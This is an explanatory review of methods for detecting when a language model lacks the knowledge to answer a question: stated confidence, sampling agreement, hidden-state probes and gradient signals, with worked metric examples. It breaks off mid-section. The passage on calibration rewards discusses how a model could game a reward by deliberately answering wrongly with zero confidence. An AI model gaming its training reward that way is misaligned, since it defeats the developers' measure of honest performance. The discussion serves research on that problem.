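# Detecting when a language model lacks the knowledge to answer: stated confidence, hidden-state probes and gradient signals

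## What it means for a model to lack knowledge, and how detectors are scored

Knowledge-gap detection means estimating whether a language model can answer a question correctly from what it learned in training. Models write wrong answers in the same fluent, assured style as right ones, so readers usually cannot tell from the wording which are wrong. A program that detected the gap could search for a document or pass the question to a person before the model answered with a guess.

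Researchers use three kinds of evidence to detect when a model lacks the knowledge to answer. They can ask the model how sure it is. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally, or compute gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make an answer more or less likely. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for gradients. They object that the internal numbers carry a text's style and length as well as the knowledge a question needs, so a probe can learn to detect style or length instead. Whether they are right depends on what these quantities are and what researchers count as not knowing.

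### From question to answer inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the example query "Beats Music is owned by", which is correctly continued with "Apple". The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied.

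Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "by" can take in something from the vector for "Music". The multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, works on one token at a time: it expands the vector into a longer one, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result again. The layer then adds both results to what it received:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

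A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. If "Apple" has the highest probability, the model can add it to the text and repeat the process to produce the next token.

To find out how the model produces "Apple", Geva and colleagues disabled parts of the computation and observed how the prediction changed. They found that early MLP blocks add facts about the subject to the hidden state at its last token ("Music"). Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final token, and attention in the later layers extracts the owner. Blocking the final token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

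Because of results like these, researchers often describe the MLP block as the place where a model stores facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) restates that view, and Wang and colleagues give it as their reason for taking gradients from the MLP blocks. It may not hold for every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early attention layers contribute more to recall than MLP blocks in models built on Qwen, one of the three model families in the GRADE tests. Both studies of recall also kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so they don't show what a model computes when it lacks the fact.

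The remaining two terms, loss and gradient, come from training. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a target token, usually as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the target. If the target "Apple" had a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.1 it is 2.30. The gradient measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and training uses it to adjust the weights. Gradient-based detection is based on the idea that a missing fact should require a different pattern of adjustment from a fact the model already has. A detector in use doesn't have the true answer, so it must either treat the model's own answer as the target (a pseudo-label) or use a loss that needs no target.

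### Labelling a gap by repeated sampling

Researchers can't directly list the facts a model contains, so they ask it the same question several times, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and count how many answers are right. By this measure, a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question when a high share of its answers are wrong. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) drew 30 answers per question and used the fraction correct as the value that a detector should predict.

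Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, show why one answer is not enough to tell whether a model knows a fact. They used ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they collected 16 random samples and the greedy answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at every step. The greedy answers about who founded Science of Mind were all correct. Those for the capital of Toledo District varied between Punta Gorda, which is correct, and Belmopan. The greedy answers for Scott McGrew's occupation were all wrong, but the correct answer, "journalist", appeared among the random samples. Facts like McGrew's occupation made up 17 percent of the data, and a test that used a single greedy answer would have classified them all as unknown.

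Later studies mostly use fewer samples and coarser classes. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers for each fact and call the fact known if at least 75 percent are correct, weak if at least 25 percent are, and unknown otherwise. When they repeated the procedure on 5,004 facts with one model, 98.9 percent of the unknown labels and 93.3 percent of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6 percent of the weak labels did.

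Wang and colleagues drop the questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time. This gives cleaner labels, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where people ask those questions too. The share of questions dropped depends on the procedure and the question set. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers per question and found that only 3 to 5 percent of questions fell between always right and always wrong. With the ten-prompt procedure, on a different set of questions, 40 percent fell into the two intermediate classes.

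### What the label misses

A model can be right by luck, and asking it the same question ten times does not rule this out, because its guesses are not independent. A model that falls back on the most common answer of the right type will repeat it ten times, and sometimes that answer will be right. By contrast, ten independent guesses on a four-option question would give eight or more right answers only about once in 2,400 tries. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) limited its questions to facts about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because such facts are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer.

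Even so, some ambiguous questions remained. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Asked which company makes the Volvo B58, the model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The reference answer was "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced in 1,000 samples. It did produce "Volvo", but a strict string comparison would have marked that wrong too.

Strict matching can reject many correct answers. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers that exact matching had marked wrong and found one that was essentially right, but a sample of 40 is too small to rule out an error rate above 10 percent. Aijaz and colleagues checked at least 1,000 samples for each model they graded and estimated their grader's error rate at 4.6 to 13.4 percent, with most of the errors being correct answers it had rejected. In a pilot, accepting alternative names for the same thing raised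 the number of English facts counted as known from 6 to 30 out of 200. Such errors can also make the labels depend on style. If a matcher rejects wordy but correct answers, length will predict the label, and a probe that has learned only length will score well.

The label also misses knowledge that the model has but does not express. In 9 percent of the questions in *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Aijaz and colleagues see little sign of such hidden knowledge, since for 91 to 98 percent of the facts they labelled unknown, none of eight samples gave the right answer. But eight samples are too few to rule it out, because a model can fail to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts even when a probe ranks it first. Aijaz and colleagues add that a fact the model never produces is a gap for any practical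 purpose. This is a fair defence of the label for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the answer, but a weaker one for someone who wants to describe what the model contains.

Whether a model appears to know an answer also depends on the wording of the prompt. Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again under other prompts. The model got between 4 and 14 percent of them wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate. Still, errors on questions labeled as known were easier to correct without supplying new facts. When Simhi and colleagues added a learned vector to the model's activations, it repaired 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known TriviaQA questions and only 5 to 7 percent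 on unknown ones.

### Ignorance, uncertainty and silence

A model can be uncertain without lacking knowledge. It is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several answers, which can be appropriate when a question has many right answers, such as a request for the name of a French city. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) distinguishes this aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove, from epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too little relevant data, indicates a knowledge gap.

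How often a model declines to answer varies for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Aijaz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 51.5 percent of the Arabic questions it could not answer and on 5.0 percent of the English ones. A detector that relied on refusals would therefore have caught about half of the gaps in Arabic and almost none in English.

Some questions, such as what Homer's mother was called, are ones nobody can answer. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates these from questions about facts that people know but a particular model does not. The distinction matters once a detector flags missing knowledge, because a search can find the answer only if somebody knows it.

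Uncertainty and ignorance differ most clearly when a model is confidently wrong, meaning that it repeats an incorrect answer across samples with high probability. A detector that measures uncertainty will misclassify such answers as knowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, counting an error as consistent only if 15 random samples all agree in meaning with the wrong greedy answer. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

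Using gradients does not by itself solve this problem. Suppose the model completes the Beats Music query with "Sony" at a probability of 0.9. With the model's own answer as the target, the loss is 0.11, the same as if it had answered "Apple" with that probability. Any gradient method therefore has to distinguish the two cases by something other than the size of the loss.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can also be wrong with high certainty when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, so a confident error doesn't always mean the model lacks that knowledge.

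### The question sets

The experiments in this field use a small number of public question sets:

- Natural Questions: real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine, paired with passages from Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA: more than 95,000 question–answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- HotpotQA: questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
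- GSM8K: 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems in words.
- MATH: more than 12,000 competition problems in mathematics.
- TruthfulQA: questions where a popular misconception competes with the true answer.

"Knowledge gap" covers different kinds of failure here. A wrong answer in TriviaQA usually means the model lacks a fact, while a wrong answer in GSM8K may come from an error in one step of a calculation, even though the model has all the knowledge it needs.

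### How detectors are scored

A detector scores each question, and a higher score means the model is more likely to answer correctly. The six questions below are invented, and "answerable" means answerable by this model.

| Question | Right answers in ten samples | Label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | answerable | 0.95 |
| B | 9 | answerable | 0.85 |
| C | 10 | answerable | 0.70 |
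| D | 8 | answerable | 0.40 |
| E | 0 (same wrong answer each time) | unanswerable | 0.80 |
| F | 1 | unanswerable | 0.20 |

Calculating accuracy requires a cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.5, the detector is right about A, B, C and F and wrong about D and E, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67 percent.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores above a randomly chosen unanswerable one. The four answerable questions (A to D) and two unanswerable ones (E and F) make eight pairs. A and B score above both E and F, while C and D score above F only, so six of the eight pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.75.

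A detector that labels every question "answerable" is right about A, B, C and D, so its accuracy is also 67 percent. But it gives every question the same score, so every pair is a tie. A tie counts as half, which makes its AUROC 0.5, the value for chance. The accuracy of a detector that always gives the more common label rises as the labels become more lopsided. In the tests by Aijaz and colleagues, 93 percent of the Arabic facts were unknown to Llama 3.1 8B, so a detector that always answered "unknown" would be right 93 percent of the time.

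Published results can also combine a fairly high accuracy with an AUROC near chance. Wang and colleagues report that Align-P, a hidden-state probe they use for comparison, reached an accuracy of 0.759 and an AUROC of 0.506 on MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B. A detector that gave almost the same verdict every time would produce similar numbers if the labels were imbalanced. The problem is worse when a test set contains only wrong answers. AUROC is then undefined because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones, and a detector that always says "unanswerable" has 100 percent accuracy.

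A detector is calibrated if its scores work as probabilities, so that about 80 percent of the questions with a score of 0.8 turn out to be answerable. AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the table by ten would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75. Giving all six questions a score of 0.67 would make the calibration essentially perfect, since two thirds of the questions are answerable, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC as their main measures because they want to sort questions into two groups. Sorting is enough for deciding when to run a search, provided someone has chosen a sensible cut-off, but telling a user that an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right requires calibrated scores.

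## Asking the model: stated confidence and other signals in its output

The simplest way to find out whether a model can answer a question is to ask the model how confident it is. The advantages are mainly practical. Asking takes only one more line in the prompt, so it works on commercial models whose weights and activations outsiders can't see, and on which they can't use probes or gradient methods. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services often withhold even the token probabilities, which leaves the text as the only evidence. The result is a sentence or a percentage that a user can read, and developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately.

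### Five signals in the output

The signal that takes the least compute is the model's yes or no when asked, before it generates an answer, whether it can answer the question. This gives only two possible scores, so it can't rank questions by how unsure the model is.

A stated percentage is a finer-grained measure of confidence. *ConfidenceBench* prompts the model to choose one of four options and give a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess.

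In P(True), a method Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022, the model judges its own answer. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to the token "True".

Token entropy can be computed without asking the model an extra question. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (−Σ *p* log *p*). If the model continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" at a probability of 0.9 and "Sony" at 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. At 0.5 each, it is 0.69. But the entropy is also 0.69 if the model splits its probability equally between "Apple" and "the", as the start of "the company Apple", even though both continuations give the same owner. Token entropy therefore mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the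 wording.

Agreement across samples, also called self-consistency, is measured by drawing several whole answers at random and counting how many match. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. If five samples read "Punta Gorda" and five read "It's Punta Gorda", comparing the strings gives an even split, but the semantic entropy is 0. If six samples mean Punta Gorda and four mean Belmopan, the semantic entropy is 0.67.

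| Signal | What the detector reads | Needs token probabilities? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | "Yes" or "no" before the answer | No | A few tokens |
| Stated percentage | A number from 0 to 100 | No | A few tokens, more if the model reasons first |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" for the model's own answer | Yes | A second prompt |
| Token entropy | Spread of probability over next tokens | Yes | Almost none |
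| Agreement, semantic entropy | How far sampled answers match in wording or meaning | Not if it only counts answers | Often five to ten full answers |

### From the first studies to current models

Kadavath and colleagues found that models' judgements of their own answers correlate somewhat with accuracy, but that models are overconfident on hard tasks, according to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work that followed. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using measured accuracy as the training target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were better calibrated than their token probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues reported that the stated percentages were still too high.

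Some current models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, covering topics such as arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25 percent gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than guessing.

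A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the Brier score also depends on how often the answers are right, which was 82.7 percent of the time for Gemini and 70.5 percent for the volunteer. Stating those percentages as their confidence on every question would have given Gemini a score of 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer therefore gained far more from telling good answers from bad ones, though this is a single person.

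Calibration also depends heavily on the questions. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the ten most accurate models have calibration errors of 20 to 57 percentage points, excluding one model without a figure. Many older models have errors above 80. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best in *ConfidenceBench*, has an error of 46 on this exam, according to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. Part of the difference arises because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had already answered incorrectly, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly.

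Other tests from 2026 show the same overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 percent confidence but was right about 82 percent of the time, whereas Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna had to pick the legal holding that fitted a case or abstain. When none of the options was correct, it still picked one 60 percent of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Rejecting every answer below 0.90 removed many of these errors. Inflated confidence can therefore still be useful, but finding the right cut-off requires labelled questions.

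A model can also report its limits by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual recall. It gives a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the test, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 in November 2025. A later model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 54 percent of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 88 percent of the rest, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

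The scores have since risen sharply, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79 percent right answers. These figures imply that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it did not get right. Two Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions they did not get right. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8 percent, but it is a very small model that probably declines most questions. A low rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model can tell which questions it knows.

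### What a stated percentage tracks

A model's confidence percentages could be poorly calibrated and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two phases. In the first, the model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, a separate prompt showed the model the answer and let it either pass the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The prompts in the first phase did not mention this choice.

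Across four models and two multiple-choice question sets, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68, while the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions, reached 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was better at predicting the model's own later choice than at predicting correctness. The median AUROC difference was 0.20 for ratings from 0 to 100, compared with 0.02 for token probability. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 4 31B gave a rating of 100 to more than 98 percent of its answers, so its ratings could barely distinguish between them.

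This gap could arise even if stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, because confidence will predict abstention well in any model that abstains when its confidence falls below some level. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probability. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. For these models, a low percentage is stronger evidence that the model would withdraw the answer than that the answer is wrong. The finding doesn't contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared calibration, not ranking.

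### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90 percent confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90 percent confidence and −0.01 at 10 percent.

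Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward under this scheme by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which would avoid any penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence of *q*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the best policy is to give the most probable answer and state its true probability. The proof needs a penalty with an upper limit. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 30 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31 even if the model stated 30 percent, so a deliberately wrong answer, with a reward of zero, would be the better choice.

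They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs with each question but sometimes leaves out the relevant ones. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was nearly the same (63.0 and 62.1 percent, respectively). On six other question sets, including TriviaQA, the new reward also reduced the error, but only to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 without training.

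The ranking results are more mixed. On HotpotQA, the average token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 of the trained percentages, despite a calibration error of 0.36. A simple probe on that model's last layer had an AUROC of only 0.55. On the six other datasets, the trained percentages did best of the three, with 0.68 against 0.60 for token probability and 0.53 for the probe.

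In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its uncertainty, using agreement across its sampled answers as the target. They draw several answers to each training question and compute an entropy from how much the answers differ in meaning. They then use questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts each entropy into a probability of error. Finally, they reward the model for stating an uncertainty close to that probability. The repeated sampling happens only during training, so the trained model can give a user its estimate without generating several answers.

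On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, training with the entropy target cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.0 to 7.2 percent and raised its AUROC from 0.52 to 0.82. Training with the Brier score alone gave an error of 15.7 percent and an AUROC of 0.83. The difference in calibration error was larger on GSM8K, which was not in the training data for either version. The error there was 3.2 percent with the entropy target and 33.3 percent with the Brier score, about the same as without training. But both versions had an AUROC of 0.67, and the untrained model reached 0.62 when the prompt let it reason about its uncertainty first. Training therefore did little to improve how well the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers on unfamiliar arithmetic problems.

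Other methods reward a model for declining to answer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gives TruthRL and Abstain-R1 as examples. It also cites AbstentionBench, a test on unanswerable questions, which found that training for reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. More reasoning when answering can help, however. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at the two higher settings.

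Changing the prompt can also reveal a model's uncertainty without any training. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gives a model each multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as a fifth option. If the model's choice changes in any way, the method treats the question as one the model can't answer. Across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, this cut the share of questions answered wrongly from 40 to 20 percent, but it also rejected right answers to about 9 percent of the questions. The combined share of wrong answers and rejected right answers fell by 10.8 points, compared with 7.7 points when the model was asked to check its own answer.

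The models rarely chose "I don't know". On MMLU-Pro, the Qwen model switched from a wrong answer to "I don't know" twice and from a wrong answer to another option 21 times. The method therefore detects unstable choices more than admissions of ignorance. Some of the instability may come from the order of the options, because the method inserts the new option at a random position. The benefit shrinks as models improve, from more than 25 points where Llama 3.1 8B was right about 32 percent of the time to none where Qwen was right about 85 percent of the time.

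### The untrained prompts in the gradient papers

The two main papers on gradients test a weak form of self-report. Wang and colleagues call their version Judge. They prompt the model to answer in one or a few words if it is sure it can answer from its internal knowledge, and to reply "Unknown" otherwise. They report accuracies between 0.40 and 0.69 on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six question sets. Accuracy was below 0.5 in four of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

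*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) found much the same in eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the models' yes-or-no judgments of whether their own answers were correct had an accuracy of 49 to 54 percent and an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.57. This is close to guessing, because the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The models answered yes about 78 percent of the time. If the most accurate model did so at the same rate, its 54 percent accuracy implies that it answered yes for about 82 percent of its right answers and 74 percent of its wrong ones.

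These results and those of the other studies show that small models answer unreliably when asked a single question about their confidence without being trained to do so. In tests by Damani and colleagues, the confidence percentages stated by models without this training had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54 on HotpotQA. Those from Jenane and colleagues' untrained model had an AUROC of 0.52. But because of its design, the Judge prompt is not a fair test of self-report in general.

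Wang and colleagues cut the reply off after 16 tokens and look for the word "Unknown". Any other reply counts as a yes, including "I'm not sure". The limit leaves enough room to answer a trivia question, but not to reason about it first. Jenane and colleagues raised the AUROC of an untrained model from 0.52 to 0.66 on factual questions just by letting it reason about its uncertainty. The limit matters more in mathematics, where the prompt asks for a few words but the label depends on whether the model solves the problem when it writes out its reasoning. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out its reasoning, it could correctly reply "Unknown" and the test would count this as an error.

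The comparison also uses an untrained prompt alongside detectors trained on labelled questions. A fairer comparison would use a model trained to state its confidence. The closest available figure is the AUROC of 0.82 that Jenane and colleagues obtained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions combined. With a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, the version of GRADE that runs before the model answers reached 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on Natural Questions. The two studies select and label their questions differently, so we can't tell from these results which method is better, but they suggest that training removes most of the gap in the Judge results.

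Longer prompts alone would probably not improve calibration much. When Damani and colleagues gave their ordinarily trained model the full instructions for analysing its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they trained a model with the new reward but left out the analysis at test time, the error was 0.09.

Other output signals do well in the same papers. In the TriviaQA tests by Kamat and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, and the model's highest token probability had one of 0.73 to 0.79. Both scored higher on all eleven models than a probe on the last layer's hidden states, which had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77, although the paper's text describes the probe as the better method. Their own gradient detector scored higher than all three, at 0.81 to 0.86. It took about twice as long as generating a single answer, while semantic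 entropy took ten times as long.

For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.825 for self-consistency, compared with 0.810 for the pre-answer version of GRADE and 0.857 for the version that uses the answer. Self-consistency's accuracy was only 0.535. A detector that ranks questions well but classifies them badly usually has a poor cut-off, which a few labelled examples could correct. On MATH and GSM8K, however, self-consistency's AUROC was at or below chance. Token entropy also did no better than chance on GSM8K with the same model. Wang and colleagues sum the entropy over all tokens, so long solutions tend to get high totals whatever the model knows. They criticise hidden-state probes for the same dependence on length.

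### When every sample is wrong in the same way

Agreement between sampled answers gets good results partly because of how the questions are labelled. Most of the GRADE tests count a question as answerable if at least eight of ten samples are right, and right answers necessarily agree with one another. Questions labelled "answerable" therefore have high agreement by definition, and the tests can only show how often the model's answers also agree when they are wrong.

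More samples don't help with such errors. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95. Ten samples will all repeat it about 60 percent of the time, and a thousand samples will contain it about 950 times. Each sample comes from the same distribution, so drawing more gives a better estimate of what the model tends to say, but no new evidence about whether the answer is true. Semantic entropy has the same limit, because it groups different wordings of the wrong answer together, which gives a value near 0. When Wang and colleagues collected 500 questions on which a model kept repeating one wrong answer, self-consistency detected none of the errors, but the way they chose the questions guaranteed this result.

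Consistent errors may become a bigger problem as models improve, because they made up a larger share of the mistakes in the bigger models that Tan and colleagues tested. Training a model on agreement between its samples would reproduce this weakness. The method of Jenane and colleagues gives a low target uncertainty to every question on which the samples agree, even if the answer is wrong. Damani and colleagues reward the model according to the true answer, so their method at least penalises confident errors during training. The model can learn from this to recognise new confident errors only if its internal computation differs between a fact it has learned and a mistake it repeats.

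## Reading hidden states with a probe

A probe is used to detect missing knowledge from a model's hidden states instead of its text. Proponents argue that a model may compute whether it can answer a question without expressing this in its reply, and that a probe can read the result with almost no extra computation.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model needs some representation of truth to predict text well. After a false statement such as "The sun orbits the Earth", the next sentence is more likely to correct a misconception than it would be after a true one. They explain that a model could still write a false statement because it generates one token at a time and can't take back earlier ones. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which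 is false.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) add in *DRIFT* that the last layers prepare the next token and may discard information about confidence that isn't needed for that. When they trained a separate detector on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC peaked around layer 20 of 28 and then declined, which fits this explanation.

A linear probe adds little computation. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for every token it processes, and a linear probe on one hidden state of 4,096 numbers adds 4,096 more. If the hidden state comes from the question, the model doesn't have to generate anything.

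### Building a probe

Suppose a developer wants to predict which trivia questions Llama 3.1 8B can answer. The model has 32 layers, and each produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, so the developer must first choose which vector to read. A common choice is the vector from a layer near the middle at the last token of the question, because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens.

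The developer then runs the model on, say, 2,000 questions and saves the chosen vector for each. The label is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest probe is a logistic classifier:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the hidden state had only three numbers, (0.5, −1, 2), with weights of (1, 0.5, 0.8) and a constant of −0.6, the sum would be 1.0 and *p* would be 0.73. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the language model, to reduce the average loss, where the loss for each question is −log *p* if it is labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*) otherwise.

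Finally, the developer tests the probe on questions it has not seen. This step is essential because the probe has more weights than training examples and can almost always fit 2,000 labels perfectly, even random ones. Developers usually limit this overfitting by penalising large weights. They also need separate questions for choosing the layer, as in *LUMOS* (2026), because picking the layer that does best on the test questions would inflate the result.

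Even new questions can share facts with the training set, and a probe trained on many labelled answers about BMW could learn something about BMW instead of detecting what the model has learned. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore made sure that no subject or object of a fact appeared in both the training and test questions.

### Before or after the answer

A probe can run before the model answers, to estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, or afterwards, to estimate whether a particular answer is correct. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, the best possible estimate beforehand is 0.5. A probe that runs after the answer could, in principle, give high scores to the right answers and low scores to the wrong ones.

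In all 12 combinations of model and question set that Bhatnagar and colleagues tested, the probe performed better when it read the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, reading the answer raised its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.94. The probe can also run while the model is still writing. On MMLU-Pro, where answers contain several steps of reasoning, the AUROC was 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with its first 5 percent.

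### The methods used for comparison

Wang and colleagues compare GRADE with four earlier methods that use hidden states. The table also includes DRIFT, a refinement from 2026.

| Method | What it reads | When it runs | Labelled examples for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | A statement's hidden state at one layer | After a statement | True and false statements |
| Align-P | Last question token, middle layer | Before the answer | 1,000 questions answered correctly, 1,000 incorrectly |
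| Internal Confidence | Last few question tokens, all layers | Before the answer | None |
| Chain-of-Embedding | Average over the answer's tokens, all layers | After the answer | None |
| DRIFT | All question tokens, one layer; optionally the answer | Before or after | Questions with graded answers |

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) predicts whether a statement is true, not whether the model can answer a question. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. They made most of the false ones by swapping table entries, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

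With OPT-6.7B, SAPLMA reached an average accuracy of 71 percent at the best of five layers. Prompting the same model with a few solved examples gave 54 percent, as did training the same network on vectors from BERT, an older text encoder. The BERT result suggests that the statements' wording alone revealed little. With Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA reached 83 percent. The method is still used, for example by *LUMOS*, which scores each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the highest. *InternalInspector I²* (2024) widens the input by also reading the outputs of the attention and feed-forward (MLP) parts of the model.

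The term Align-P comes from *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), where it measures the share of questions for which the probe correctly predicts, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. Wang and colleagues use the name for the probe itself.

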